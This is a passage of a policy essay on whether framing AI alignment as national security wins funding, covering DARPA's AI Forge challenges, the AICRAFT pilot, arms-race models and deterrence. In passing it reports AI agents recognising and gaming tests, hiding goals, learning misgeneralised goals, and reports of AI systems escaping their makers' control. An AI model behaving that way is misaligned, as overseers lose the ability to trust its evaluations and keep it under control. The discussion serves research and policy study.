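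The investigation of the letters made the growth look worse. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, acting alone, had mailed them. Ivins was a microbiologist at the Army's main biodefense laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years. Investigators traced the spores to a flask he maintained. They also found that he had worked alone in the laboratory at night just before each mailing and could not explain why. They linked his motive partly to his career, because his vaccine program was failing in 2001 and was "suddenly rejuvenated" after the attacks. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

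Scientists have questioned part of the FBI's case. A National Research Council committee reviewed the laboratory work at the FBI's request, and its main conclusion is the title of the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The spores in the letters shared genetic features with those in the flask, which is consistent with the FBI's account, but investigators had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising independently. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) added that the FBI didn't understand well enough how such mutations arise and had not measured the uncertainty of its comparisons. Neither review took a position on whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI replied that it had relied on the whole investigation, never on the science alone, as quoted in Fox News' *Panel finds no conclusive evidence to identify source of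 2001 anthrax attacks*. Some of Ivins's former co-workers still doubted that he could have made the powder, according to CBS News' *GAO Says FBI's Anthrax Investigation Was Flawed* (2014).

If the FBI was right, a biodefense researcher caused the attack, and the country responded by giving more people access to dangerous pathogens. Agencies did introduce checks on the reliability of laboratory staff, but in 2009 GAO found that nobody had evaluated whether the checks worked. If the FBI was wrong, the attack is not an example of insider risk, though insiders with access would still pose one. AI safety programs could face a similar problem. In Hammond's Manhattan Project, for example, each new team of researchers would need access to the dangerous experimental models.

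### Paying to take apart a rival's weapons

Cooperative Threat Reduction, often called Nunn-Lugar after the senators who proposed it, is a more encouraging precedent. Woolf (2001) explains in *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* that Congress created it in 1991 to help the former Soviet republics transport, store and eliminate nuclear weapons safely. The United States had no such program before then.

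In the fall of 1991, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed letting the Pentagon spend up to $1 billion to help the collapsing Soviet Union, including humanitarian aid and the dismantling of weapons. They withdrew the plan in November because too many colleagues saw it as foreign aid during a recession. Within weeks, Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar proposed $400 million, mainly for securing and destroying weapons, and the Senate approved it 86 to 8.

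Congress seldom provides such a neat comparison between two ways of presenting similar spending. But the second plan also cost much less, and by then Nunn and Lugar had briefed other senators on new research about how Soviet warheads might go astray. The Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2003) notes that many supporters saw the program as an emergency response. The emergency was real, because strategic nuclear weapons were spread across four republics of a disintegrating state.

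At first, the defense label didn't bring new money. Congress allowed the Pentagon to move $400 million a year out of other defense accounts, so every dollar for Soviet warheads came from an American program whose managers wanted to keep it. Spending was slow, and some of the authority expired unused. The program later got its own budget line, usually between $300 million and $500 million a year, or around 0.15 percent of the defense budget in the mid-1990s.

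It bought a lot. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their nuclear warheads to Russia. Over about two decades, the program helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles. Some of those missiles would have been dismantled anyway under arms control treaties, but Russia was short of money to do it. In related projects, the Energy Department was helping Russia dispose of weapons plutonium and replace its last plutonium-producing reactors with fossil-fuel plants, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009).

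The program continued to face resistance in Congress. Critics argued that if Americans paid to scrap old missiles, Russia could spend what it saved on new ones. Congress therefore required the president to certify that each recipient met certain conditions, such as complying with arms control agreements. In 2002 the Bush administration could not certify Russia, and new projects stalled until Congress allowed a waiver. Lawmakers also barred the program from building homes for retired Soviet officers, and for a time refused to pay for a plant to destroy chemical weapons. In 2009 the waivers were still in dispute, as was Russia's reluctance to let Americans into its weapons sites.

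The program kept expanding into new areas. Pentagon spending on its biological work rose from $12 million in 2001 to about $68 million in 2007, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and Sell and Watson give an estimate of $241 million for 2013. By then the work included disease surveillance. As Russia became less willing to cooperate on biology, the Pentagon shifted its effort to other former Soviet states. By 2015, Russia had ended most of its participation, and US threat reduction had spread well beyond the former Soviet states. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015) describes efforts to train foreign laboratory staff and guard against insider threats.

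The program shows that a defense budget can pay to make a rival's dangerous technology safer, and can do so for decades. But such a program may remain a small part of that budget, and its supporters may spend a lot of time defending it. The biggest difference from AI is that Russia in the 1990s was poor and wanted help. A government that believes it is competing with China for the most powerful technology in the world would find it much harder to justify paying for Chinese safety work.

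### Climate change as a security threat

In 2007 eleven retired American generals and admirals called climate change a "threat multiplier", and the UN Security Council debated climate change for the first time. Presidents, intelligence chiefs and defense secretaries later took up the idea. If a security label from respected military figures were enough to raise budgets, it should have raised them for climate change.

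Federal climate spending started growing long before climate change got a security label. The White House budget office counted $2.4 billion in 1993 and $11.6 billion in 2014. The 2009 stimulus law added about $26 billion, which its supporters justified as a way out of a recession. The largest American climate law, passed in 2022, contained an estimated $370 billion for climate and energy, much of it in tax credits. Its sponsors named it the Inflation Reduction Act and talked mainly about energy bills, factories and jobs. Security arguments may have won over a few hesitant people, but supporters of these laws relied on other arguments.

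The security agencies spent much less. The CIA opened a small climate center in 2009. Republican lawmakers tried to cut off its money, and the agency closed it in 2012. The Pentagon asked for $3.1 billion for climate in fiscal 2023, about 0.4 percent of its budget request. Around two-thirds of this was to help military bases withstand floods, storms and power failures. That is sensible but does little to slow global warming. In 2025, under a new administration, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth canceled Pentagon climate studies.

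The label did so little here because climate change is slow, has no enemy behind it, and was already a partisan issue in the United States by 2007. Calling it a security threat did not make it less partisan. AI is in a better position politically, because both parties have members who worry about it. But the Pentagon paid mainly to protect its own operations from climate change, and it may likewise prefer to pay for AI research that makes its own systems work.

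### What framing experiments have found

Budgets have many causes, so researchers sometimes test framing directly by giving different groups of people different descriptions of the same issue. In 2012, Teresa Myers and colleagues randomly assigned a national sample of Americans to read a news article that presented climate change as a problem for the environment, public health or national security. The public health article was the most likely to make readers hopeful. The security article seemed to backfire with the people a security argument was supposed to win over, those who already doubted or dismissed climate change, and some of them became angry.

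The experiment measured participants' emotions after they read one article, not their willingness to approve a budget. Years of hearing the same message from trusted officers could have a different effect. In 2016, Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath tested other justifications for climate policy, such as its economic and health benefits. Their result was similarly discouraging, since changing the justification did little for public support.

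For AI, a direct test would be to describe the same safety program to some people as protection against foreign enemies and to others as consumer protection or science, then ask how much the government should spend on it. Existing experiments have not done this. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, who read about either AI's catastrophic risks or its immediate harms. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about them but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns, but it does not show that security language would persuade voters to pay for alignment research.

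Even a large effect on voters might not matter much, because the people who matter most for defense money are the few dozen members of the Appropriations committees. They may respond more to a classified briefing or a letter from an employer in their district than to anything a survey can measure.

### The AI institutes and their changing names

Britain's AI institute was well funded before "security" was added to its name. In April 2023 the government committed an initial £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI. When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, ministers promised to continue its yearly funding for the rest of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that year it reported funding of about £66 million a year. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI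 safety* (2026) reported that the American center's $10 million was about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of around $80 million, or roughly £60 million. These figures are too rough to show a small change, but they rule out a large increase after the renaming.

The institute's official remit did change. The Center for AI Policy noted that the institute would now concentrate on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would leave out bias and freedom of speech. In practice, the remit narrowed less than this suggests. In July 2025 the institute and its partners announced £15 million for research on alignment, where the "perpetrator" may be the AI system itself. The new name may have protected the budget from ministers who disliked the old one, and a comparison of budget totals would not show that effect.

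The American AI Safety Institute has been renamed twice, while its allocation has stayed at $10 million a year. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI and directed it toward national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In the fall of 2026 it became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This isn't a pure test of the label, because none of the names contains the word "security", but a mission focused on security threats did not bring the center more money.

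Congress has tried to give it more. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the center in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities, and he offered and then withdrew an amendment to raise it to $100 million. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored a higher figure but didn't want to risk delaying the bill. Obernolte also withdrew a second amendment that would have removed a limit on how many technical experts the center could hire.

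The amendment would have covered the cheaper versions of the Federation of American Scientists' CAISI+, while the current bill would pay for less than a third of the cheapest. The $20 million would also be only an authorization, which appropriators could ignore. In early November the center still had its $10 million and operated under a different name from the one in the bill.

The center struggled even though people were alarmed about AI. In September, after reports that AI systems had escaped their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the center more money. By November the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its findings, and its staff were informally reporting to the White House. Some people hoped this closeness to the president would help its budget.

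At the same meeting, committee members voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would put into law the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing power and data. Obernolte argued that universities, not just large companies, should be able to do advanced AI research. It won bipartisan support without any appeal to a foreign threat, as the testing center had. Neither bill had an appropriation.

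## What has defense money bought in alignment research so far?

DARPA chooses most of its own projects, so it could start paying for alignment research without waiting for Congress to pass a bill. By early December 2026, that funding had produced a research agenda drawn up with AI companies, a list of about 130 interested universities, and a pilot that offered six researchers two weeks of engineering help each. None of this work appears to have led to published research results yet. DARPA's older programs on explaining and protecting AI produced results, some of which people still use.

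### What earlier programs left behind

DARPA's Explainable AI program ran from 2017 to 2021. Its teams built systems that explained their outputs to users, then tested whether the explanations helped people do a task. The Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception program, which began in 2019, studied tricks such as printed patterns that make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Assured Autonomy sought mathematical guarantees for aircraft and ground vehicles that rely on machine learning, according to Longterm Wiki's *DARPA Assured Autonomy Program*.

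The programs left behind mostly free software. The Explainable AI teams produced an open-source toolkit, and the robustness program supported IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which lets developers attack their own models and test defenses. DARPA also helped pay for work at MIT by David Bau and colleagues, who identified what individual units inside image networks respond to. Interpretability researchers now ask similar questions about language models.

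None of these programs solved the problem it was named after. Large language models became the main kind of AI while DARPA was still funding work on image classifiers, and the new models were harder to explain. The tools outlasted the programs, but DARPA usually closes a program after a few years, so it had to start again. DARPA is still looking for guarantees. In 2026 it invited proposals for CLARA, which combines machine learning with rule-based reasoning for uses such as medical decisions and planning military action (*DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, Military & Aerospace Electronics).

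### From one sentence to a program

The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces its introduction, which describes a race for "global dominance" that the United States must win. But a later sentence in the plan recommends a research program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). DARPA would lead it, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of basic science at universities.

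The plan justified this on the practical grounds that developers often cannot explain why a language model gave a particular answer, which makes such models hard to use where lives are at stake. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* counted about 19 recommendations that involved the Pentagon and noted that the plan could not order anyone to carry them out. The plan also could not appropriate money. The think tank IFP had asked the White House for something similar, "moonshots" on the reliability and security of AI, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the sentence when it appeared.

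The sentence led to AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF developed jointly with help from CAISI. In January 2026 they held a workshop for eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on 15 research challenges, which DARPA's *AI Forge* sets out in detail. On June 1 NSF and DARPA published the challenges and asked universities what they could contribute.

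DARPA received nearly 130 responses, but they fall short of proving the "urgent, nationwide demand" the agency claimed. Responses were limited to eight pages and committed the universities to nothing, so they mostly showed that research offices had noticed a funding opportunity. Still, *About AI Forge*, a page from GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, lists 129 participating institutions, including MIT, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Harvard, as well as many universities that are not known for AI safety. If AI Forge draws some of the latter into the field, it will ease the shortage of researchers that would limit any larger program.

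DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) outlines several projects a year, each lasting up to a year and costing between $750,000 and $3 million, or possibly more. DARPA capped first-round projects at $1.5 million each, not counting computing. Each university could submit one five-page proposal on one challenge. The best teams would present at a "Pitch Day", and a council led by DARPA and NSF would choose the winners. AI companies would contribute computing power and access to their models, according to program manager Marge's August slides (2026), in *Frontier AI for National Security*. DARPA wants teams to release their results under open-source licenses.

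In August the program's site listed no active projects or published outcomes. Later that month, GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* described the first round as closed. The site then promised a schedule for the next round on October 23. DARPA does not appear to have named any winners.

A project at the $1.5 million limit would get as much in its 12 months as the average team in a highly competitive Pentagon program for university research gets in a year. Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026) reports that the program's October grants, to teams that combine several disciplines and often several universities, averaged $7.5 million over five years. A professor with a five-year grant can take on doctoral students and let them try difficult problems they may not solve, but a 12-month project is better suited to an experiment on an existing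 model. The winners would also have to demonstrate their results at the end.

Ten such projects a year would cost $15 million, which is more than CAISI's whole budget but only about a third of one percent of DARPA's. The Pentagon's basic research budget was $2.40 billion in fiscal 2026, and the administration requested $2.14 billion for 2027 (Department of War, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)*, 2026). AI Forge began just as the White House was proposing to cut the defense funding most useful to university researchers.

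### What the 15 challenges ask for

About half of the challenges would fit a civilian alignment agenda with little editing. The rest deal with attackers, general reliability or military conditions. The table's last column is a rough judgment because several challenges belong in more than one group.

| Area | What DARPA wants researchers to do | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find what inside a model causes its behavior | Alignment |
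| Interpretability | Trace failures that emerge only after many steps | General reliability |
| Interpretability | Automate explanations without producing fluent but false ones | Alignment |
| Interpretability | Explain why an AI agent took a series of actions | Alignment |
| Interpretability | Check scientific work by AI that surpasses human experts | Alignment |
| Control | Make models recognize their own uncertainty and ask for guidance | Alignment |
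| Control | Record who or what made each part of an AI system | Software security |
| Control | Confine agents that may not be trustworthy | Alignment |
| Control | Correct or pause an agent without disrupting a mission | Alignment, under military conditions |
| Control | Design tests that predict how an agent will behave in real use | Alignment |
| Robustness | Withstand tampering with training data | Software security |
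| Robustness | Resist attackers who learn and adapt | Software security |
| Robustness | Keep a group of agents working after an enemy subverts some of them | Software security, under military conditions |
| Robustness | Protect systems that keep learning in the field | Military needs |
| Robustness | Measure resistance to attack well enough to certify a system | Military needs |

The challenge on uncertainty addresses two problems that alignment researchers have studied for years. Goal misspecification means that the training objective fails to capture what people want. Goal misgeneralization means that a model learns a goal that fits its training but is wrong in other settings. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent dodged the obstacles, ignored the coin and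 ran to the right-hand end.

DARPA defines misgeneralization differently, as a capability that works in training and then fails badly in a new situation. But the agent in the coin game kept its capability and used it to pursue the wrong goal, which is what alignment researchers fear in a much more powerful system. A system that stops working in unfamiliar conditions is a more ordinary engineering problem. A university team could meet much of this challenge by building a model that detects when a situation is unfamiliar, and still make no progress on a model that is confidently wrong about what people want.

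The challenge on testing is closer to the usual alignment concern. DARPA observes that capable agents can learn to recognize a test and "game" it, so it wants tests for deception and for goals that drift over time, along with estimates of how likely rare, catastrophic failures are. Agents that game tests would also make the results of a crash program for alignment hard to judge.

Civilian funders want answers to some of the same questions. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, asks researchers to explain why models still learn goals that fail in unfamiliar conditions and to develop tests that predict later behavior. This overlap makes it hard to dismiss DARPA's agenda as relabeled weapons work.

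Two other challenges concern AI that people may not be able to simply trust or check. One is how to judge scientific results from systems with more expertise than any human reviewer. Alignment researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and it matters more as AI does a larger share of research. The other is how to confine an agent, on the assumption that it may have learned goals its operator doesn't share. That assumption would have been odd in a military research program ten years ago.

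Some of the requirements are clearly military. Agents that handle data at several levels of classification must not leak secrets between levels, and people must be able to correct an agent without slowing down a fast operation. In its challenge on systems that keep learning in the field, DARPA takes "the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". It therefore asks only how to protect these systems from tampering, whereas a civilian safety researcher might first ask whether anyone should use a system that keeps changing during combat.

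DARPA judges an AI system by whether it follows "operator intent", and none of its 15 challenges covers what the system should do if the operator gives an unlawful order. The challenges also leave out society's resilience to AI, including how to respond to incidents, which has its own chapter in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international agenda for safety research.

DARPA says it chose these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff, and Marge argues that the market will not solve them by itself. That argument is convincing for agents that handle classified data, but less so for interpretability and testing, which the leading AI companies already work on, partly because their customers want predictable agents. University teams may repeat the companies' unpublished work there, though they could at least check the companies' findings if they had good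 enough access to the companies' models.

DARPA revises the agenda every six months. The second version, which GovSignals posted in the fall, has nine challenges under four headings. One challenge is to control AI systems that do research on their own. Alignment researchers have long worried about such systems because they could help build their own successors before anyone knows how to make those successors safe. The second version also emphasizes missions more than the first. For example, it includes the question of how people can keep authority over agents when a mission's objectives change.

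### Six researchers, two weeks each

In 2026 DARPA paid Judd Rosenblatt's company, AE Studio, to run a pilot called AICRAFT (Artificial Intelligence Control Research Amplification & Framework for Talent) as one of the agency's seedling projects. This was a very small version of the moonshot funding Rosenblatt had asked for.

AE Studio believes that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them. Machine-learning engineers are much more numerous, so lending some of them to alignment researchers might speed the field up. The pilot was to work like this:

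1. Researchers sent in a 500-word summary of an idea by March 27, 2026, and AE Studio would pick six.
2. Each of the six would spend about two hours a week directing a team of the company's engineers for two weeks, and receive $1,000.
3. The engineers would put at least 60 hours into each idea and write a report on what they found.
4. AE Studio would recommend promising pilots to DARPA, which might pay for another three months of work.

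Six pilots at 60 hours each come to 360 hours, or about nine weeks of work for one engineer. Researchers can usefully rule out some ideas in that time, but they can't show that an idea would keep a very powerful system safe. The pilots also can't really show that borrowed engineers speed up research, because nobody is testing similar ideas without them. No results from the pilots appear to be public.

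One forum user asked what kind of alignment the sponsors had in mind, since making today's language models more reliable is a different task from aligning superhuman AI programmers that will build the next generation. AE Studio replied that it would evaluate the proposals itself and wanted many kinds of ideas, especially ones nobody else would fund. This suits a seedling, but it leaves open what DARPA would want to see before paying for more.

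AE Studio also hopes that good results will persuade the government to invest far more in alignment. It advertises that three government procurement marketplaces have rated its work "awardable", which makes the company easier for agencies to hire. Because the same company chooses the ideas, tests them and recommends which should continue, outsiders can't judge whether the pilot worked until they see the reports.

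### Should alignment researchers take the money?

AE Studio advertised AICRAFT on an internet forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work, and some readers were unhappy about it. One, who was strongly opposed to war, argued that militaries are the worst possible group to help because they are especially likely to misuse AI and want some of their systems to be dangerous. The critic said that an AI system aligned with a military will do what that military wants, and thought AI needed firm moral principles of its own. They also cited American military action in Iran and Venezuela, which they considered illegal, as a reason not to cooperate.

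Defenders of the pilot replied that the Department of War will build the same AI systems whether or not alignment researchers help, but with less expert advice if they refuse. The defenders also said the department has a strong incentive to take alignment seriously because it cannot use systems that hide their goals or behave unpredictably. They added that AICRAFT is basic research (budget category 6.1), the same kind of work that the National Science Foundation funds.

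The critic is right that alignment protects people only as far as the operator's intentions do. If a commander orders an unlawful attack, a drone that follows orders perfectly is worse than one that malfunctions. But hardly anyone, including the other side's civilians, would be safer if a military lost control of its own AI.

Who pays for openly published research also matters less than the critic suggests. A scientist who turns down DARPA, does the same experiment with a charity's money and publishes the result has helped the Pentagon nearly as much. Refusing makes more difference when military money would have changed what the scientist worked on, or when the results would have stayed inside the government. Knowing that a grant falls under category 6.1, basic research, doesn't settle whether refusing it would make a difference, because the Pentagon can have a military use in mind even for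 basic research.

The defenders are almost certainly right that the military will build AI anyway. The Pentagon requested $48.9 billion for AI for fiscal 2027, and a boycott by a few hundred researchers would not change that. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let its contract expire, and the Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

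However, two of the defenders' claims are in tension. If the military cannot use unreliable AI, withholding research on reliability would delay military use of AI, which is what the critic wants. If the military will use AI anyway, it needs reliability less than the defenders say. Most likely, commanders will use flawed systems for some tasks and hold back on others until the systems improve. Better alignment would then make each use safer but increase the number of uses. If it cut the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and the military responded by running 3,000 missions with AI instead of 1,000, failures would rise from 10 to 15.

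The argument also assumes that a researcher who refuses is hard to replace. With so many universities interested in AI Forge, another capable team will probably take a grant that one professor turns down. The refusal would then have little effect on either the research or the military. AICRAFT supports the defenders' argument better, because it looks for ideas that nobody would otherwise test.

Companies already train their models to refuse harmful requests, so one defender was unfair to dismiss the call for moral principles as a wish rather than a technical proposal. AE Studio itself counts this training among current safety methods, though it complains that people get around it within hours of a model's release. Making refusals hold is a legitimate alignment problem, but a military sponsor may not want to pay for that research if the model might one day refuse an order.

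The case for taking defense money is strongest for published research on problems that civilian funders would also recognize, such as designing tests that a model cannot game. It is much weaker for a project on keeping a group of agents fighting after an enemy has subverted some of them, because the military is the main beneficiary. Researchers who object to all military work on principle can refuse both kinds of project, and the predictions that the funding's defenders make about the Pentagon give them no reason to reconsider.

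## Does the framing speed up an arms race?

Advocates of defense funding hope that governments will fear AI enough to pay for safety research. Critics expect governments to fear each other instead and build more powerful AI faster. Theory and history support the critics' case against projects that aim to beat China to superintelligence, but their case against a modest research program that publishes its results is much weaker.

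### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma. A state that feels unsafe arms itself. Its neighbors can't be sure that the weapons are only for defense, so they arm too. Even if none of them wants a war, they all end up poorer and no safer.

Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and whether attacking is easier than defending. A border fort alarms hardly anyone because it can't be used to invade the country next door. The dilemma is worst when the same weapons serve for both attack and defense and whoever strikes first gains a lot.

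A purely defensive measure can still look threatening. A country with a perfect shield against missiles could attack others without fearing retaliation, which is one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses.

AI comes close to Jervis's worst case. A model that finds software flaws can help people fix them or exploit them, and a satellite photograph of a data center does not show what the chips inside are training. Some strategists also expect the first superintelligence to give its owner a lasting military advantage, and a government that believes this would be uneasy letting a rival build it first.

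### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described such a race mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and three numbers determine what happens:

- **Capability (*c*)** is a team's skill at building AI, which the model draws at random between 0 and some maximum.
- **Safety (*s*)** is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
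- **Enmity (*e*)** is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

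Suppose an American team has a capability of 0.9, a Chinese team has 0.6, and both know it. If the Americans choose safety *s*, the Chinese team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − 0.3, so its chance of success is at most *s* − 0.3. If it lets the Americans win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore let them win as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − 0.3, or *s* ≤ 0.3/*e*. The Americans choose the highest safety level that meets this condition.

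At an enmity of 1, the Americans choose a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. At an enmity of 0.5 they choose 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 percent. The Americans win both times. All the Chinese team does is frighten them into taking risks. The same formula gives the chance of disaster for other leads:

| Lead in capability | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
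| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% |

The table supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a large lead leaves more room for safety. But if enmity doubles, the lead has to double to keep the danger the same. A campaign that gets money for a bigger lead by convincing Americans that a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction could easily fail to reduce the danger.

Knowing more about the race can also make it more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2 both choose complete safety if neither knows any capabilities, including its own. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33 percent. If each knows both, the chance rises to 42 percent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. With five fully informed teams, it is 67 percent. Armstrong and colleagues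 suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

These percentages are not forecasts, because they come from a simplified model with one race, one winner, the same enmity between all teams, and no spies. Readers discussing the paper in *AI arms race*, an online thread, suggested adding a government regulator. They also pointed out that developers need some kinds of safety to make AI work at all. An army has little use for a drone that doesn't follow instructions, so precautions don't always slow a team down. The most important omission for a debate about research funding is that no team in the model can look for safety methods that slow it down less.

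### What talk of a race can do

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of an AI race from the risks of talking about one. They argued that race rhetoric can do harm even if nobody is racing yet, because it makes careful discussion of safety seem like a luxury and may persuade other countries to start racing. They wanted AI researchers to challenge this language and to describe AI development as something countries could work on together.

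The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows how a mistaken belief can keep affecting policy after it has been disproved. American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. Kennedy's administration kept expanding its missile force anyway, and the Soviet Union built up its own over the following years. Soviet leaders had other reasons for their buildup, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis, so the false alarm doesn't fully explain it.

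*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how people use the AI race to argue against regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law. That year OpenAI also warned the White House, in its advice, that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

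Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks that giving up regulation to win the race makes sense only if three things are true: the lead lasts, rules slow innovation down a lot, and going faster makes the country safer. He rejects all three. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The figures come from a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, so they measure users' preferences rather than military usefulness. They also date from early 2025, but they still give reason to doubt any safety plan that depends on staying years ahead.

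Abiri's argument doesn't count against all security framing. He accepts that AI raises national security problems and wants stronger rules partly for that reason. The anonymous framework that circulated in November 2026 uses the security label to justify inspecting AI companies, which is the opposite of what he fears. The label becomes a problem for regulation when people take "security" to mean "getting there before China".

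### A prize that could start a war

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. People who want a race usually hold these beliefs, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the same beliefs are also reasons not to race. A country about to lose its ability to defend itself might attack before its rival finishes. Hurried developers are more likely to lose control of what they build. And if everything works, the few people in charge of the system would be too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

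Katzke and Futerman therefore think governments face a trust dilemma and not the better-known prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would most like both to hold back, but doesn't want to be the only one that does. Some made-up payoffs for the United States show the difference:

| | China holds back | China races |
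|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** US holds back | 3 | 0 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** US races | 4 | 1 |
| **Trust dilemma:** US holds back | 4 | 0 |
| **Trust dilemma:** US races | 3 | 1 |

With the trust-dilemma payoffs, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Inspections could raise its confidence above that level, and speeches about an inevitable race could lower it. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of confidence would justify holding back, and only an enforceable agreement would help.

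Which game the two countries are playing depends largely on how hard alignment is. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a year or two would give a reasonable chance of getting safety right. If that's right, racing against a rival that holds back could be the best outcome for the United States, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If a superintelligence built in a hurry would probably escape everyone's control, winning is worth much less. Nobody has good enough evidence to settle how hard alignment is, and a government could make a terrible mistake by overestimating or underestimating the difficulty.

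Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, also opposes a national crash project. He made the case in a March 2025 article in The Economist, which the center's site lists as *Dan warns against a Manhattan Project for AI*. That month he also published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that such a project would need huge data centers and a large staff, so it could not stay secret, and that China would notice it and have strong reason to stop it.

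They proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI, in the hope that none would try. The sabotage might start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, the state could attack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data center. The strategy also includes keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and making more chips at home.

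A serious problem for MAIM is that an attempt at AI dominance may look like an ordinary commercial training run, whereas everyone can recognize a nuclear attack. Governments would have to agree on which projects justify sabotage. Better algorithms could also advance a project without new buildings that satellites could photograph. A country might attack early because it expects sabotage to become impossible later, and bombing a data center could start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

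Hendrycks and his coauthors use the language of national security throughout, yet they conclude that no country should try to win outright. So the framing can support restraint as well as racing, although in their version the restraint rests on a threat of attack.

### Warnings on behalf of humanity

*Against Aschenbrenner*, the forum critique of *Situational Awareness*, is more pessimistic about security framing. It builds on the work of the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied why great powers so often fail to act on threats to all of humanity. Sears argued that success depends on whether the great powers agree that the danger to humanity comes first. When they are rivals, each tends to treat the danger as a reason to strengthen itself.

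His clearest example of failure is the attempt to control atomic energy after the Second World War. In June 1946 the American representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority take charge of dangerous nuclear work everywhere, with no country able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. That December a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not proceed without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

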